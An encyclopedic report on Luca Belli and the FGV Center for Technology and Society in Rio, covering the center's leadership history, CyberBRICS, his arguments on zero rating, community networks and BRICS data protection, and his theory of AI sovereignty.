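# Luca Belli and the FGV Center for Technology and Society: leadership and research agenda

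## Who is Luca Belli, and how has the center he directs changed?

Luca Belli is a legal scholar who works on how governments regulate the internet, personal data and artificial intelligence (AI). He is a professor at the Rio de Janeiro law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private Brazilian foundation that runs schools and research institutes. He directs the law school's Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), which studies the legal, social and cultural effects of information technology. He also leads the center's CyberBRICS project, which compares the digital policies of the BRICS countries: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The BRICS group has since admitted more members.

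Joaquim Falcão founded the school in 2002 and led it until 2017. Fortes (2019), who had taught there for about a decade, writes in *A institucionalização da educação e da pesquisa jurídica* that Falcão's team wanted students to work through concrete problems instead of listening to lectures. The team also thought Brazil had too few institutions capable of long-term thinking about the country. Ronaldo Lemos, an intellectual property lawyer, founded CTS-FGV a year after the school, with similar aims. New (2006), in *Centre Highlights Brazil’s Leadership In IP, Free/Open Source Issues*, reported Lemos's view that the school's research should "help to think about Brazilian institutions in a long-term perspective".

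Belli came to Rio from Europe, where he took a master's degree in law at Turin and a doctorate in public law at Panthéon-Assas in Paris, according to his staff profile, FGV Direito Rio's *Luca Belli*. Before joining FGV, he worked as an expert on net neutrality for the Council of Europe, the human rights organization in Strasbourg. Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must not favor, slow or block traffic based on its source, destination or content. An earlier profile, Internet Policy Review's *Luca Belli*, also lists work in the Council's Internet Governance Unit and consulting for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet.

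None of Belli's biographies gives the date he joined CTS-FGV. ICANNWiki first listed him as a senior researcher there and later as a professor. He was at the center by 2016, when he co-wrote *Submission to IGF MAG from the Center for Technology and Society* (Maciel, Belli and colleagues, 2016) on its behalf. The submission was addressed to the advisers of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy.

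Belli is also an editor of *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal, and directs CPDP LatAm, the Latin American edition of the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference. He advises the Brazilian government through several appointed bodies. Under a 2018 FGV regulation, the opinions that Belli and other staff members express in articles and interviews are their own and not necessarily the foundation's.

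### Who ran the center after Lemos?

According to WordDisk's *Ronaldo Lemos*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, Lemos directed CTS-FGV until 2013 and Nelson Jobim, a former Supreme Court justice, succeeded him. The claim about Jobim is weakly supported. It has no footnote, and a Mozilla wiki page about Lemos makes the same claim in almost identical wording, so the two pages probably share a source. No page from those years places Jobim at the center.

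The little evidence from the time points to somebody else. In October 2014, Barros (2014) interviewed the lawyer Luiz Fernando Marrey Moncau and introduced him as the center's *gestor* (manager) and a researcher there. Two more people held the post or something like it. Marília Maciel was the center's coordinator before she moved to DiploFoundation, a training and research organization, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Marília Maciel*, which gives no dates. Ivar Hartmann led the center at some point while he taught at FGV, which IPIE's *Ivar Hartmann* dates from 2013 to 2020. Insper, his present employer, dates the start of that period to 2012 and says he "coordinated" the center (*Ivar Alberto Glasherster Martins Lange Hartmann*). Jobim may have held a titular post while a manager such as Moncau did the daily work, which would reconcile the accounts, but this is a guess.

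No page dates Belli's own appointment either, but his biographies suggest that he took over the center between 2018 and early 2024. His Internet Policy Review profile, whose latest dated item is from 2018, credits him with more than 30 publications and lists him as head of CyberBRICS but not of the center. In September 2019 he signed a newspaper article as coordinator of CyberBRICS, again with no mention of leading CTS-FGV. An undated contributors' note, *About the authors*, lists him as head of both and appears to be later, since it credits him with more than 50 publications. In February 2024, CyberBRICS's *Professor Luca Belli appointed member of the new Brazilian Cybersecurity Committee* called him "CTS-FGV Coordinator". He may have taken over when Hartmann left FGV in 2020, though no evidence connects the two events.

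FGV Direito Rio calls Belli the center's director. CyberBRICS' team page lists him as "CTS-FGV Coordinator" but uses "directs" in the same entry, so the difference between the titles seems minor. He still held the post in 2026, according to his most recent profile, Tech Policy Press' *Luca Belli*.

### The program in 2006, in the mid-2010s and in 2026

In 2006 the center was mainly a place for people who thought copyright was too strict. Its best-known project was the Brazilian branch of Creative Commons, a set of ready-made licenses that let authors give others permission in advance to copy their work, on conditions such as credit or non-commercial use. Lemos supported it on economic as well as cultural grounds. He argued that letting people reuse a work without negotiating each time lowers the cost of access to knowledge, which benefits poorer countries most.

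Other projects had similar aims. A legal support group advised people who wrote free software (software that anyone may study, change and share), and the federal government commissioned a study of how the law should treat such software. The access to knowledge project sought amendments to Brazil's copyright law. Open Business, run jointly with groups in South Africa and the United Kingdom, mapped firms that made money while giving content away. The center also worked with Trama, a large Brazilian record company, on its use of Creative Commons licenses. Internet governance and privacy were already on the center's agenda, but New contains little about them.

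Ten years later the center's focus had shifted from who owns content to who controls the network and the platforms. In April 2014 Congress passed the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's bill of rights for the internet, after debates in which Moncau took an active part. That year the center held one conference on net neutrality and another on human rights and online terms of service, the contracts that users accept when they join a platform (CTS-FGV's *Events*). A book-length study of such contracts, sponsored by the Council of Europe, came out in 2016. Belli is the sixth of its seven listed authors (Centre de Droit Public Comparé's *Luca BELLI*).

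His own project in these years was "Internet Governance @ FGV". According to CTS-FGV's *O Projeto*, the researchers mapped how governments, companies and civil society groups write rules for the internet, and also took part in that process, including work on the Marco Civil and a draft data protection law. As part of that participation, seven researchers and interns ran sessions and a training event at the 2015 IGF in João Pessoa, and in April 2017 the center hosted the South School on Internet Governance, a course with live broadcasts (CTS-FGV's *News*). The center also contributed research to a study by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) of NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance that Brazil hosted in 2014. The study examined which of the meeting's procedures had worked and what the IGF could learn from them.

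FGV Direito Rio's *Center for Technology and Society* gives the fullest account of the center in 2026. Intellectual property is no longer on the center's list of research areas, though one staff member, Walter Britto Gaspar, wrote an introduction to Creative Commons. He now works on CyberBRICS.

| | 2006 | 2014–2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | Intellectual property, access to knowledge, free software, open business models, internet governance, privacy | Net neutrality, terms of service, internet governance; Creative Commons continues | Internet governance and digital transformation, data protection and cybersecurity, platforms, digital infrastructures, AI, data science |
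| Partners | Yale, Creative Commons, LINK Centre (Johannesburg), Copy South group (Kent) | APC, DiploFoundation, Internet Society, Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, ICANN (which coordinates domain names) | FGV's communication school, the European Union's delegation to Brazil, Democracy Reporting International, research institutes in BRICS countries |
| Known funders | Ford Foundation, Open Society, Canada's International Development Research Centre, Brazilian government | International Development Research Centre (NETmundial study), Council of Europe (terms-of-service study) | Not stated for most projects |

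The center's current projects are closely related to the work of regulators. One group meets weekly to study how platforms and generative AI services comply with Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD), and its findings are intended for both the national data protection authority (ANPD) and companies. Another project is collecting court cases to build risk indicators for online shops, which could support a private insurance scheme for data protection failures. A third compares rules that bind dominant digital firms in advance with action by the competition agency after the harm. Researchers have also checked the transparency commitments of the ten most downloaded social media apps in Brazil against international standards.

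The center's funding is harder to trace than its research themes. In 2006, foundations and the Brazilian government paid for its projects. For 2026, FGV Direito Rio names partners more readily than funders, and the partnership with the European Union's delegation belongs to Media and Democracy, a project that FGV's communication school started. It is therefore not possible to tell whether a change of funders contributed to the change of subject.

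### CyberBRICS

A published launch date for CyberBRICS is hard to find, but the project was running by early 2019. The oldest posts on its site include commentary on a Chinese e-commerce law of August 2018 and a Russian "internet sovereignty" bill of February 2019. The project describes itself as the first to compare the digital policies of the five original BRICS countries.

The project's stated premise is that most growth of the internet over the next decade will probably take place in Asia, Latin America and Africa, particularly in the BRICS. The next billion users will probably come from there, along with their data, their inventions and the policies they need. The BRICS governments are also cooperating more on science and technology, so it is useful to know how their rules differ. The argument is weak where it narrows from three continents to a handful of countries, since Indonesia or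 Nigeria would fit the forecast at least as well as Russia does. The project has also given a reason that does not depend on growth, which is that the data protection laws of the BRICS would soon cover nearly half of the world's population.

CyberBRICS depends more on a network than on staff in Rio. The Centre for Internet and Society in India is a partner, and Alison Gillwald, who runs the South African institute Research ICT Africa, has sat on the board. The network also includes associated scholars, visiting professors and non-resident fellows, who mostly write about the law of their own country. For example, Andrey Shcherbovich of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow has covered Russian laws on "fake news", and Sagwadi Mabunda of the University of the Western Cape has covered cybercrime and privacy in South Africa. This arrangement provides local knowledge of five legal systems, in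 several languages, at low cost. As a result, much of what appears under the CyberBRICS name is by people whom Belli convenes but does not employ.

The project first focused on data protection and cybersecurity. In September 2019, after BRICS ministers had declared new digital infrastructure a priority, Belli argued in the press that 5G mobile networks and connected devices required the five countries to cooperate on security, and the project held an event on the same theme. A book comparing cybersecurity rules followed in 2021. Its launch webinar was partly about "digital sovereignty", a country's control over its own digital systems. It was mostly Belli's colleagues who brought AI into the project. Two Indian associated scholars criticized "ethical AI" principles in 2019, and in 2021 Gaspar and Yasmin Curzi, another CTS-FGV researcher, argued that Brazil's official AI strategy was too vague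 to count as a strategy. Belli developed his theory of AI sovereignty alongside this discussion, which others in the project had already begun.

### How much of the change is his doing?

The center's largest change, the end of intellectual property as its main focus, probably began before Belli had any say in it. The change is consistent with the departure of the people who had built the intellectual property program. Sérgio Branco taught the subject at FGV from 2006 to 2013 and is then listed as a co-founder of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), according to CopyrightX's *Sérgio Branco*. Carlos Affonso Souza, another founder, was vice-coordinator of CTS-FGV when Maciel and Souza (2011), in *Multi-stakeholder participation on internet governance*, examined such participation from a developing country's perspective. Lemos became ITS Rio's director. They set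 it up as an independent think tank, but its members came from several universities, including FGV, so the separation was not complete (Columbia Global Centers' *ITS*).

In ITS Rio's *Annual Report 2016* (2017), Souza dates the group's first work, on copyright, to 2003, the year CTS-FGV opened. He jokes that the group has moved from one Rio beach to the next, from Copacabana to Botafogo, where FGV is located, and then to Flamengo. The founders evidently regard the early CTS-FGV years as part of their history.

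At ITS Rio, which Belli never led, the same people also moved from copyright towards data and infrastructure, at about the same time as CTS-FGV. By 2015 they were running workshops against mass surveillance, explaining Bitcoin, drafting a plan for internet access in public schools for the Lemann Foundation and writing the privacy policy for a state government's online login. This suggests that the whole field shifted, driven more by new technologies and laws than by any one director's taste. ITS Rio kept intellectual property among its topics, while CTS-FGV eventually dropped it, as one would expect if its specialists had left.

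Even so, the old program continued after they left. CopyrightX's *Eduardo Magrani* describes Magrani, a CTS-FGV researcher, as coordinating both Creative Commons Brazil and the access to knowledge project in 2013. The center was still adapting the Creative Commons licenses to Brazilian law when Barros visited in October 2014.

Moncau was arguing for net neutrality in Congress before April 2014, and internet governance had been on the center's list since 2006. Neither topic began with Belli, although his work in Strasbourg might suggest that net neutrality did. He made both more international and published on them at a rate that nobody else at the center seems to have matched. The center's interest in data protection also predated him. In that 2014 interview, Moncau was already calling for a specific law on personal data that would cover banks and health insurers as well as websites. Once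 Brazil had such a law, a center for technology law could hardly have ignored it under any director.

Some of the current program is clearly other people's work. Curzi coordinates a study group, shared with a diversity program, on online hate speech and on political violence against women and racial minorities. The projects on content moderation, elections and digital markets also have little visible connection to Belli's own themes, although as director he presumably helped approve or host them.

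Belli's influence is easiest to see in CyberBRICS. Every biography that mentions the project lists him as its leader. It supplies a large share of the center's fellows and has tied the center's work on data, security and infrastructure to the BRICS countries. The center's interest in the developing world predates his arrival at FGV, however. In 2006 Lemos's team already had a project, Cultura Livre, for dialogue between developing countries on culture and intellectual property, and the team's Open Business partners included South Africans. Belli moved that interest from copyright to digital regulation and gave it a standing network. A firmer conclusion would require the date of his appointment, to check which of the center's new themes came before him and which came after.

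## What has he argued about internet access and personal data?

Before Belli turned to the BRICS countries, he worked mainly on net neutrality. An operator that slows down a competitor's video service clearly violates net neutrality. Zero rating, which he discusses in MediaLaws' *From Net Neutrality to Net Feudality*, is a harder case because the operator exempts certain apps from the customer's data allowance without slowing or blocking anything.

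In 2016, the Brazilian operator Vivo sold a week of mobile internet with 400 megabytes (MB) of data for 10 reais, and Facebook use did not count towards the total. Each megabyte used on other apps cost the customer 2.5 centavos. A competing messaging app that used 100 MB a week, a quarter of the allowance, would therefore have cost 2.50 reais, while Facebook cost nothing.

Now suppose the 400 MB run out on the fourth day. The customer can still send messages and photos in the free app until the week ends, but a link from a friend to a news story will not open. Without buying more data or finding Wi-Fi, the customer also cannot use the competing app, apply for a job online or check whether a rumor is true.

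### The comparison with Minitel

In *Net neutrality, zero rating and the Minitelisation of the internet*, Belli (2017) starts from the idea that the internet is a general-purpose network whose users, rather than the operator, decide what it is for. Anyone connected can also invent a service and offer it to everyone else without permission.

By contrast, Minitel, the French network of home terminals that preceded the web, let only its operator add services, and the government had to approve them. People used Minitel to send messages, buy train tickets and order from catalogs. The operator charged by the minute through the telephone bill and passed part of the money to the companies behind the services. By the end of the 1980s, a quarter of French residents had access to the network, as Félix Tréguer writes in *The Community Network Manual* (2018), a handbook Belli edited.

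Belli fears that zero rating will turn the mobile internet into something similar, a process he calls "Minitelisation". A free app attracts customers mainly when their data allowance is small, so an operator that relies on free apps has a reason to keep allowances small and extra data expensive. Customers then stay with the free apps, and any new competitor starts with a price disadvantage. Operators also tend to choose apps that are already popular. In Brazil in 2016, the free apps were Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter and the music service Deezer.

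Tréguer reports that Benjamin Bayart, who ran a non-profit internet provider in France, was already warning of a "Minitel 2.0" in 2007. The comparison is imperfect, since a Minitel user could not reach an open network, while a customer with a zero-rated plan can pay for access to one. Belli replies that the price stops poor customers from leaving.

Belli distinguishes four kinds of free-data plan. In the first, the operator picks the free apps; in the second, an app's owner pays for its traffic; in the third, a platform such as Facebook's Free Basics offers a set of simple services; and in the fourth, a sponsor pays for a quantity of data to use anywhere online. He considers only the fourth fully compatible with net neutrality. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried it with the operator Orange in several African countries, selling a cheap phone that came with 500 MB of data a month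 for six months.

### Does free access bring people online?

The best argument for zero rating compares it with no access at all. In many developing countries, a data plan takes a large part of a monthly income. Free messaging lets people who cannot afford a plan reach relatives, customers and employers. Some of them will find the internet useful and start paying for it, which gives operators more money to extend their networks. A ban takes the free app away immediately without guaranteeing cheaper general data. Economists who take this view expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks and want regulators to act only against plans that do demonstrable harm.

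Both sides can find support in a survey of eight developing countries by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper access. It found that 28% of people who had used zero rating had given it up and become paying customers. Another 35% combined the free service with a paid plan, and 37% combined it with public Wi-Fi. Belli adds the last two groups together and concludes that zero rating keeps 72% of users inside the sponsored apps. This conclusion is too strong, because people with a paid plan or Wi-Fi can evidently reach the rest of the internet. Another result supports him better, as 82% preferred access to the whole internet with a time or data limit over unlimited use of a few sites.

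Belli's evidence on prices is suggestive but weak. According to the consultancy Rewheel, the Dutch operator KPN doubled its data allowances a week after the regulator acted against zero rating in January 2015. Rewheel also reported an 80% fall in KPN's price for mobile data, but measured it from November 2014, before the decision. In Brazil, Belli found that allowances doubled and the price per megabyte fell by 60% when Claro stopped offering free Facebook and Twitter. Yet his own list of Brazilian plans from 2016 shows Claro offering both again. Mobile data prices were falling in many places anyway, and none of these figures compares similar customers with and without zero-rated apps.

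In February 2016, India's regulator banned plans that charge different prices for different content, without waiting for better data. It did so partly because new users would otherwise know only what the selected services showed them. During the consultation, Facebook had sent its users notifications urging them to write to the regulator in support of Free Basics. Belli sees this as a warning about what a company can do when it controls people's only source of information.

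### Neutrality rules and networks that residents build

Belli's first remedy is a legal rule that operators should treat all traffic equally by default, with exceptions only when they are necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. He developed this position in a 2013 report for the Council of Europe, written with Matthijs van Bergen, which treated net neutrality as a human rights issue. *Net Neutrality Compendium* (Belli and De Filippi, 2016) collects work on human rights, competition and the future of the internet, with a preface by Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers. The Council adopted a non-binding recommendation on net neutrality the same year. According to Belli's biography on the Alliance for Affordable Internet's website, the Council used his work in preparing it.

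Net neutrality rules don't help places that no operator wants to serve. For these places, Belli recommends community networks, which residents plan, build and run as shared property. He argues that people have a right to do this. He calls it "network self-determination" and derives it from existing rights to free association, free expression and the self-determination of peoples. He adds that governments still have a duty to provide universal service.

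A simple community network consists of wireless routers on rooftops, each within range of at least one other. The routers pass traffic from house to house, and at least one connects to the wider internet, so the neighbors share that connection. The neighbors can also run their own services inside the network, such as a chat server or a radio station. In *The Community Network Manual*, Steven Mansour and Sascha Meinrath advise residents to begin with partners such as schools, libraries and small businesses. The group then chooses a pilot area, agrees on a budget in public, installs the equipment and trains local people to maintain it.

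Roger Baig Viñas, Leandro Navarro and Ramon Roca i Tió give the manual's fullest account of financing, describing guifi.net in Catalonia. Neighbors in a rural county started it in 2004 because commercial operators did not serve them. By August 2018 it had more than 35,000 working nodes and connected over 100,000 people. Its users pay for the infrastructure, and investors may be households that want a connection, lenders who want interest or companies that want customers. More than 30 small internet providers sell services over the common network, and written rules determine how participants share its costs. People who leave can claim compensation for their contributions, but the equipment stays. The network's rule is to double capacity when use exceeds half of it. Baig Viñas, Navarro and Roca i Tió advise others to plan on replacing electronics within four years and cables after 10 to 15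 years.

Other networks are much smaller. Farmers in Lancashire, England, began laying their own fiber in 2011 and had connected about 5,000 properties by 2018. QuintanaLibre, in the Argentine province of Córdoba, belongs to a group of networks that also connects three schools. The Fumaça network in the state of Rio de Janeiro serves one village.

Belli calls community networks a complement to commercial ones rather than "a silver bullet", since they need good planning and governance. The experience of guifi.net raises two further difficulties. Belli recommends community networks especially where operators cannot make a profit, but Baig Viñas and colleagues warn that a project confined to such areas will rarely sustain itself, because it needs some better-off customers to subsidize the rest. Belli also expects these networks to be neutral by default, because the users are the provider. At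 guifi.net, however, one internet provider used its control of access routers to harm competitors. Community networks also address the problem of zero rating only partly. A rooftop network helps people at home, but a prepaid customer in a city usually has coverage already and cannot afford more data.

### How CyberBRICS compared data protection laws

Belli's work on personal data is mainly comparative. For the CyberBRICS project, researchers examined each country's law using the same numbered list of questions, such as how it defines personal data, what rights it gives people and when data may leave the country. FGV Rio Law says the project aims to map existing rules, identify good practices and suggest policy, and lists Fudan University, Hong Kong University and the University of Cape Town among the partners. Belli and Doneda (2022) argued in *Data Protection in the BRICS Countries* that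 the five systems were growing closer. A book published in 2025 extended this argument.

In that book, *Building bridges to foster sustainable data flows amongst the BRICS countries* (Gaspar and Belli, 2025) describes a "skeleton" shared by the five countries' data protection laws. All five define personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, though South Africa's also protects companies. All five require organizations to collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than they need and answer for what they do with it. People can see and correct their data, withdraw consent and have data deleted if an organization processed it with their consent.

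The BRICS countries never agreed to give their laws these common features. IAPP's *Data protection frameworks emerging in the BRICS countries* attributes the similarities mainly to common models, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The similarities are therefore weak evidence of a distinct BRICS approach. Gaspar and Belli find more originality in the details. India, for example, is building a system of "consent managers", intermediaries through which people can give, review and withdraw permission to share their data. China's law bans using automated decisions to charge customers unfairly different prices.

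The differences are largest where the state is involved, as Gaspar and Belli's comparison shows:

| | Must data stay in the country? | Regulator | Room for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | ANPD; formally independent, but the Justice Ministry sets its budget | The law does not cover public safety, defense, state security or criminal investigations |
| Russia | Yes, for citizens' data, since 2015 | Roskomnadzor, part of the government | Broad powers with little oversight |
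| India | Generally no, but yes for some financial and insurance data | Data Protection Board, not yet operating when they wrote | The government can exempt its own agencies, for example on grounds of security or public order |
| China | Yes by default, in their reading | Cyberspace Administration, part of the government | Security laws use broad terms such as "public security" |
| South Africa | No | Information Regulator, answerable to parliament | Exemptions for public bodies in limited cases |

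These gaps matter more than the common definitions, because a right to see one's data is of little use against an agency that the law exempts. Belli (2025), in *Understanding the BRICS countries, their digital cooperation, and their emerging data protection*, concedes that unrestricted government access "may undermine the very essence of data protection principles". But the book compares the design of the systems, and he says it does not aim to analyze how BRICS governments misuse data. Its findings about convergence are therefore mostly about legal texts.

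Gaspar and Belli are more sympathetic to the Russian and Chinese regulators than many European lawyers would be. They accept the criticism that neither regulator is independent, but they see an advantage in a single large authority that can add a department for each new problem. A new agency may wait years for staff and money. By their count, South Africa's regulator took ten years to become effective. Their point about speed is fair, but it does not answer the objection that a regulator inside the government is badly placed to restrain it.

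Their main proposal has the same problem. They want the BRICS to ease data transfers through model contract clauses, which regulators would approve and companies would copy into their agreements. They prefer clauses to a treaty or to formal recognition of one another's laws because clauses are quicker to adopt. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it cannot stop a security service from demanding the data.

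Cybersecurity law explains part of the divergence. From 2012 onwards, Chinese lawmakers treated data protection as an extension of public order and national security. Network operators in China must grade their systems from 1 to 5 and protect them accordingly. Russia can block websites that break its rule on local storage. In both countries, the measures that protect data from outsiders also increase the government's control over it.

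### Brazilian practice in 2025–2026

Brazil has strong rules on paper for both internet access and personal data. The Marco Civil has required operators to treat internet traffic neutrally since 2014, and a 2016 decree spells out the exceptions. Lawyers still disagree about zero rating. Some say the law lets operators make purely commercial deals as long as they do not block or slow other traffic. Others reply that Congress set a rule in advance, and that officials who ask only whether a plan harms competition or consumers have replaced that rule with a weaker test.

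Little has been published on what operators have offered since 2025. In October 2023 the practice was still common enough for Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, to campaign against it. Its *Acesse os fatos* (2023) argued that operators break the law twice, by cutting customers off when their allowance ends and by letting only certain apps through. It also accused Anatel, the telecom regulator, of ignoring the procedure for authorizing exceptions. The same year Belli moderated a session on zero rating at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. Digital Watch's *DCNN (Un)Fair Share and Zero Rating* (2023) lists a member of Anatel's board and a representative of Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, among the speakers. Seven years after Belli's main papers on the subject, the debate in Brazil was still about whether anyone would enforce the rule.

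Data protection has moved further. The Justice Ministry published a first draft of the LGPD for consultation in 2010, and Congress passed the law in 2018 after years of hearings. The ANPD followed in 2020, together with an advisory council of 23 members from government, business, unions, universities and civil society. Gaspar and Belli consider Brazil a model for public participation in making such rules but much less successful at carrying them out. CTS-FGV's study group on LGPD compliance works on implementation, and its usefulness depends on whether the regulator has the means to act on its findings.

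Brazil raised the ANPD to the status of a regulatory agency in 2025, which the law firm Azevedo Sette counts among the year's important developments. The change will resolve Gaspar and Belli's complaint about independence only if the agency also gains control of its budget.

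## What does he mean by AI sovereignty, and does the idea hold up?

Belli treats internet access and data protection as parts of the larger problem of how much say a country has over the AI systems its people use. In *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil* (2023), he defined AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, develop and regulate AI systems". He warned that a country using only foreign AI would probably become a "digital colony".

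Suppose a health ministry buys a foreign AI model to sort patients by urgency. Officials who understand the model can tell where it makes mistakes. Engineers who can develop such systems can adapt or replace it, and a capable regulator can hold the supplier to local law. Without these abilities, the ministry depends on the supplier's goodwill. Belli and Ahmad Bhinder point out in their August 2026 report, *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, that the supplier of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it at any time. Bhinder works for the report's publisher, the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body.

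The theory grew out of earlier work on digital sovereignty. In *Digital Sovereignty from the BRICS Countries* (2024), Min Jiang and Belli define digital sovereignty as the capacity to shape digital infrastructure, data, services and protocols. Belli (2024), in *BRICS countries and AI sovereignty*, adds that technology companies now hold a "private sovereignty", because the design of their systems determines what people, firms and governments can do. He bases his legal argument on the right of peoples to self-determination, which he had already invoked for community networks. The argument extends this established right by analogy, since Belli and Bhinder do not claim that international law recognizes a separate right to AI sovereignty.

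In *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries* (2025), Belli says he coined the term in 2023 and that the chip company Nvidia and the software company Oracle took it up in their marketing from early 2024. The order of events does not show that they got it from him, and Nvidia dates its own program for national AI to 2019.

### Eight layers that depend on one another

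Belli calls the conditions for AI sovereignty Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) and arranges them as layers of a stack. The first layer is data, which developers use to train models, and the second is software, which includes the models themselves. Computing capacity means the chips, servers and data centers that train and run models, all of which need electric power. Meaningful connectivity, or internet access good enough to be fully useful, lets people reach AI services and lets local firms collect data. A digitally literate population supplies engineers, as well as users who can judge a system's output. Cybersecurity protects all of this from attack, and regulation sets the terms on which companies may offer AI.

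A weakness in one layer can spread to others. In Belli's main example, zero rating keeps poorer Brazilians inside a few dominant apps, so the owners of those apps collect most of the personal data. Other businesses then struggle to assemble data sets for training AI, which turns a connectivity problem into a data problem and then a software problem. Similarly, a dry year makes hydropower scarce, which raises the price of electricity and the cost of running a data center.

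In the 2025 paper, Belli calls the eight layers "equally important". His examples support the claim that the layers are connected, but not that they matter equally. A country short of electricity can often import it from a neighbor, but one short of advanced chips must buy them in a market where Nvidia holds a share of more than 80%. Belli and Bhinder, who report that figure, therefore describe computing as one of the most decisive bottlenecks for advanced AI.

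### Brazil, layer by layer

Belli used Brazil as his test case in 2023, and his figures date from that year or earlier. He praised the country's open data policy and the LGPD but found that enforcement had barely begun. On software, he thought Brazil had given up an early lead. The first Lula government promoted free software from 2003 to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The Temer government reversed the policy in 2016, and public offices turned mainly to foreign providers. Belli also saw no policy to create demand for Brazilian software, as China does through government purchasing.

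Brazil's computing capacity included Ceitec, the only semiconductor producer in Latin America. The Bolsonaro government decided to sell it, but the next Lula government suspended the sale and revived a support program for the chip industry. Belli adds that access to cloud services is not enough if those services do not comply with national law. His example is the education platforms of two large US companies, which gave no information about how they complied with the LGPD.

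He reported that the number of Brazilians online had doubled in ten years, but that more than 70% of them, and about 85% of those on low incomes, mainly had access to a small set of zero-rated apps. He cites a 2021 survey for the consumer group Idec that, judging by its title, covered only classes C, D and E, the middle and lower bands of Brazil's income scale, so it is a doubtful source for a figure about everyone online.

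Electricity was the strongest layer. Belli put the renewable share of Brazil's annual energy needs at between 70% and 80%, which presumably refers to electricity. Most of it came from hydropower, but planning for dry years was weak. Digital literacy was further behind. A national policy on digital education had just passed, but he objected that it was aimed at the young, although adults whose jobs AI may change had never been taught these skills either. In cybersecurity, the telecom, banking and electricity sectors each had their own rules, but Brazil had no general law or national agency. On regulation, Congress was still debating its general AI bill, and Belli feared that a vague law would achieve little without a regulator able to fill in the details.

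The biggest change has been in public investment. In 2023 Belli and his colleagues criticized Brazil's 2021 AI strategy, which did not say who was responsible for carrying it out or how the results would be assessed. The government announced a new plan, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), in 2024. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the plan's stated investment at about 23 billion reais through 2028, including major upgrades to the country's supercomputers. That is roughly 4 billion dollars at 2025 exchange rates. For comparison, SK Group and Amazon announced 5.1 billion dollars for a single data center in South Korea, according to the same report.

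Germano Johansson Neto, Viviane Farias da Costa and Walter Britto Gaspar published a CyberBRICS study of the plan in *The African Journal of Information and Communication* in 2024. Drawing on their work, Belli credits the plan with linking research, computing, training and government purchasing, which the 2021 strategy had failed to do. He still sees problems with financing and coordination between institutions. The plan is not a law, so its effect depends on whether later budgets and ministries follow it.

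Brazil has had more success with public digital systems. Pix, the central bank's instant payment service, has about 172 million users, according to Tanner and colleagues. CyberBRICS has added such systems to its research on AI sovereignty because they can support AI services and AI can improve them. However, Belli and Bhinder warn that public systems often run on foreign cloud services and hardware, which only moves the dependence to a less visible layer.

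### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Belli has revised the list several times. The DCO report has twelve enablers. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published his essay *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), which returns to eight.

| | 2023 | 2025 | DCO report, August 2026 | Carnegie essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
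| 1 | Data governance | Personal and non-personal data | Data | Data |
| 2 | Algorithmic governance | Software and algorithmic models | Software, AI models and open source | Software and models |
| 3 | Computational capacity | Computational capacity | Computing, semiconductors and hardware | Hardware and infrastructure |
| 4 | Meaningful connectivity | Meaningful connectivity | Meaningful connectivity | Meaningful connectivity |
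| 5 | Reliable electrical power | Electric power | Energy and power infrastructure | Energy and mineral resources |
| 6 | Digitally literate population | Digital literacy | Skilled people and research | "Humanware": literacy and resilience |
| 7 | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and resilience | Cybersecurity |
| 8 | Regulatory framework | AI-related risk management | Risk-based regulation and governance | AI safety frameworks |
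| Added | | | Resistance to manipulation, capital, supply chains, technical standards | |

The eighth layer's new name is a smaller change than it looks. The 2025 paper alone uses three labels for the layer, among them "risk-based regulation". The DCO report keeps that label and includes cooperation on AI safety under it. In the Carnegie essay, regulation becomes something governments should do at every layer, for example by requiring suppliers to let customers move their data elsewhere. The description of the layer has narrowed, though. In 2023 it covered ethics, data protection and AI law. In the essay, it covers whether models are robust, predictable and in line with domestic standards, but not people's rights.

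Money is a more important addition. The 2023 list did not include it as a separate item, although Belli already wanted Brazil to make it easier for its software industry to obtain capital. Technical standards also matter in their own right, because countries that don't take part in the bodies that write them have to follow rules made elsewhere.

### The 2026 revision

The Carnegie essay sets out three "pillars" that give the layers a common purpose. The first, agency, is the ability to make choices that matter while depending on others. A government has agency if it can switch suppliers, impose conditions on them, adapt their technology and take part in writing international rules, even if it does not own every layer.

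Interoperability means that systems from different suppliers work together, so customers can switch suppliers. Belli notes that this is useless if there is no other supplier to choose, so he wants governments to support alternatives as well as require common standards. Openness, his third pillar, means software, models and standards that others can inspect and reuse. It lowers the cost of entry, but large firms can build open components into closed products and keep most of the profit. A country also needs people who can modify open software, or it remains a passive user.

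Belli uses the pillars to identify "sovereignty-washing", the practice of calling a project sovereign when it gives a country little real control. He asks whether the project increases the country's ability to choose, whether it reduces dependence on one supplier, and whether it stays open without creating new weaknesses. A "national" AI system built on a model that a foreign company controls would fail. The DCO report has four similar tests, including one that the essay lacks, on whether a project protects fundamental rights and competition.

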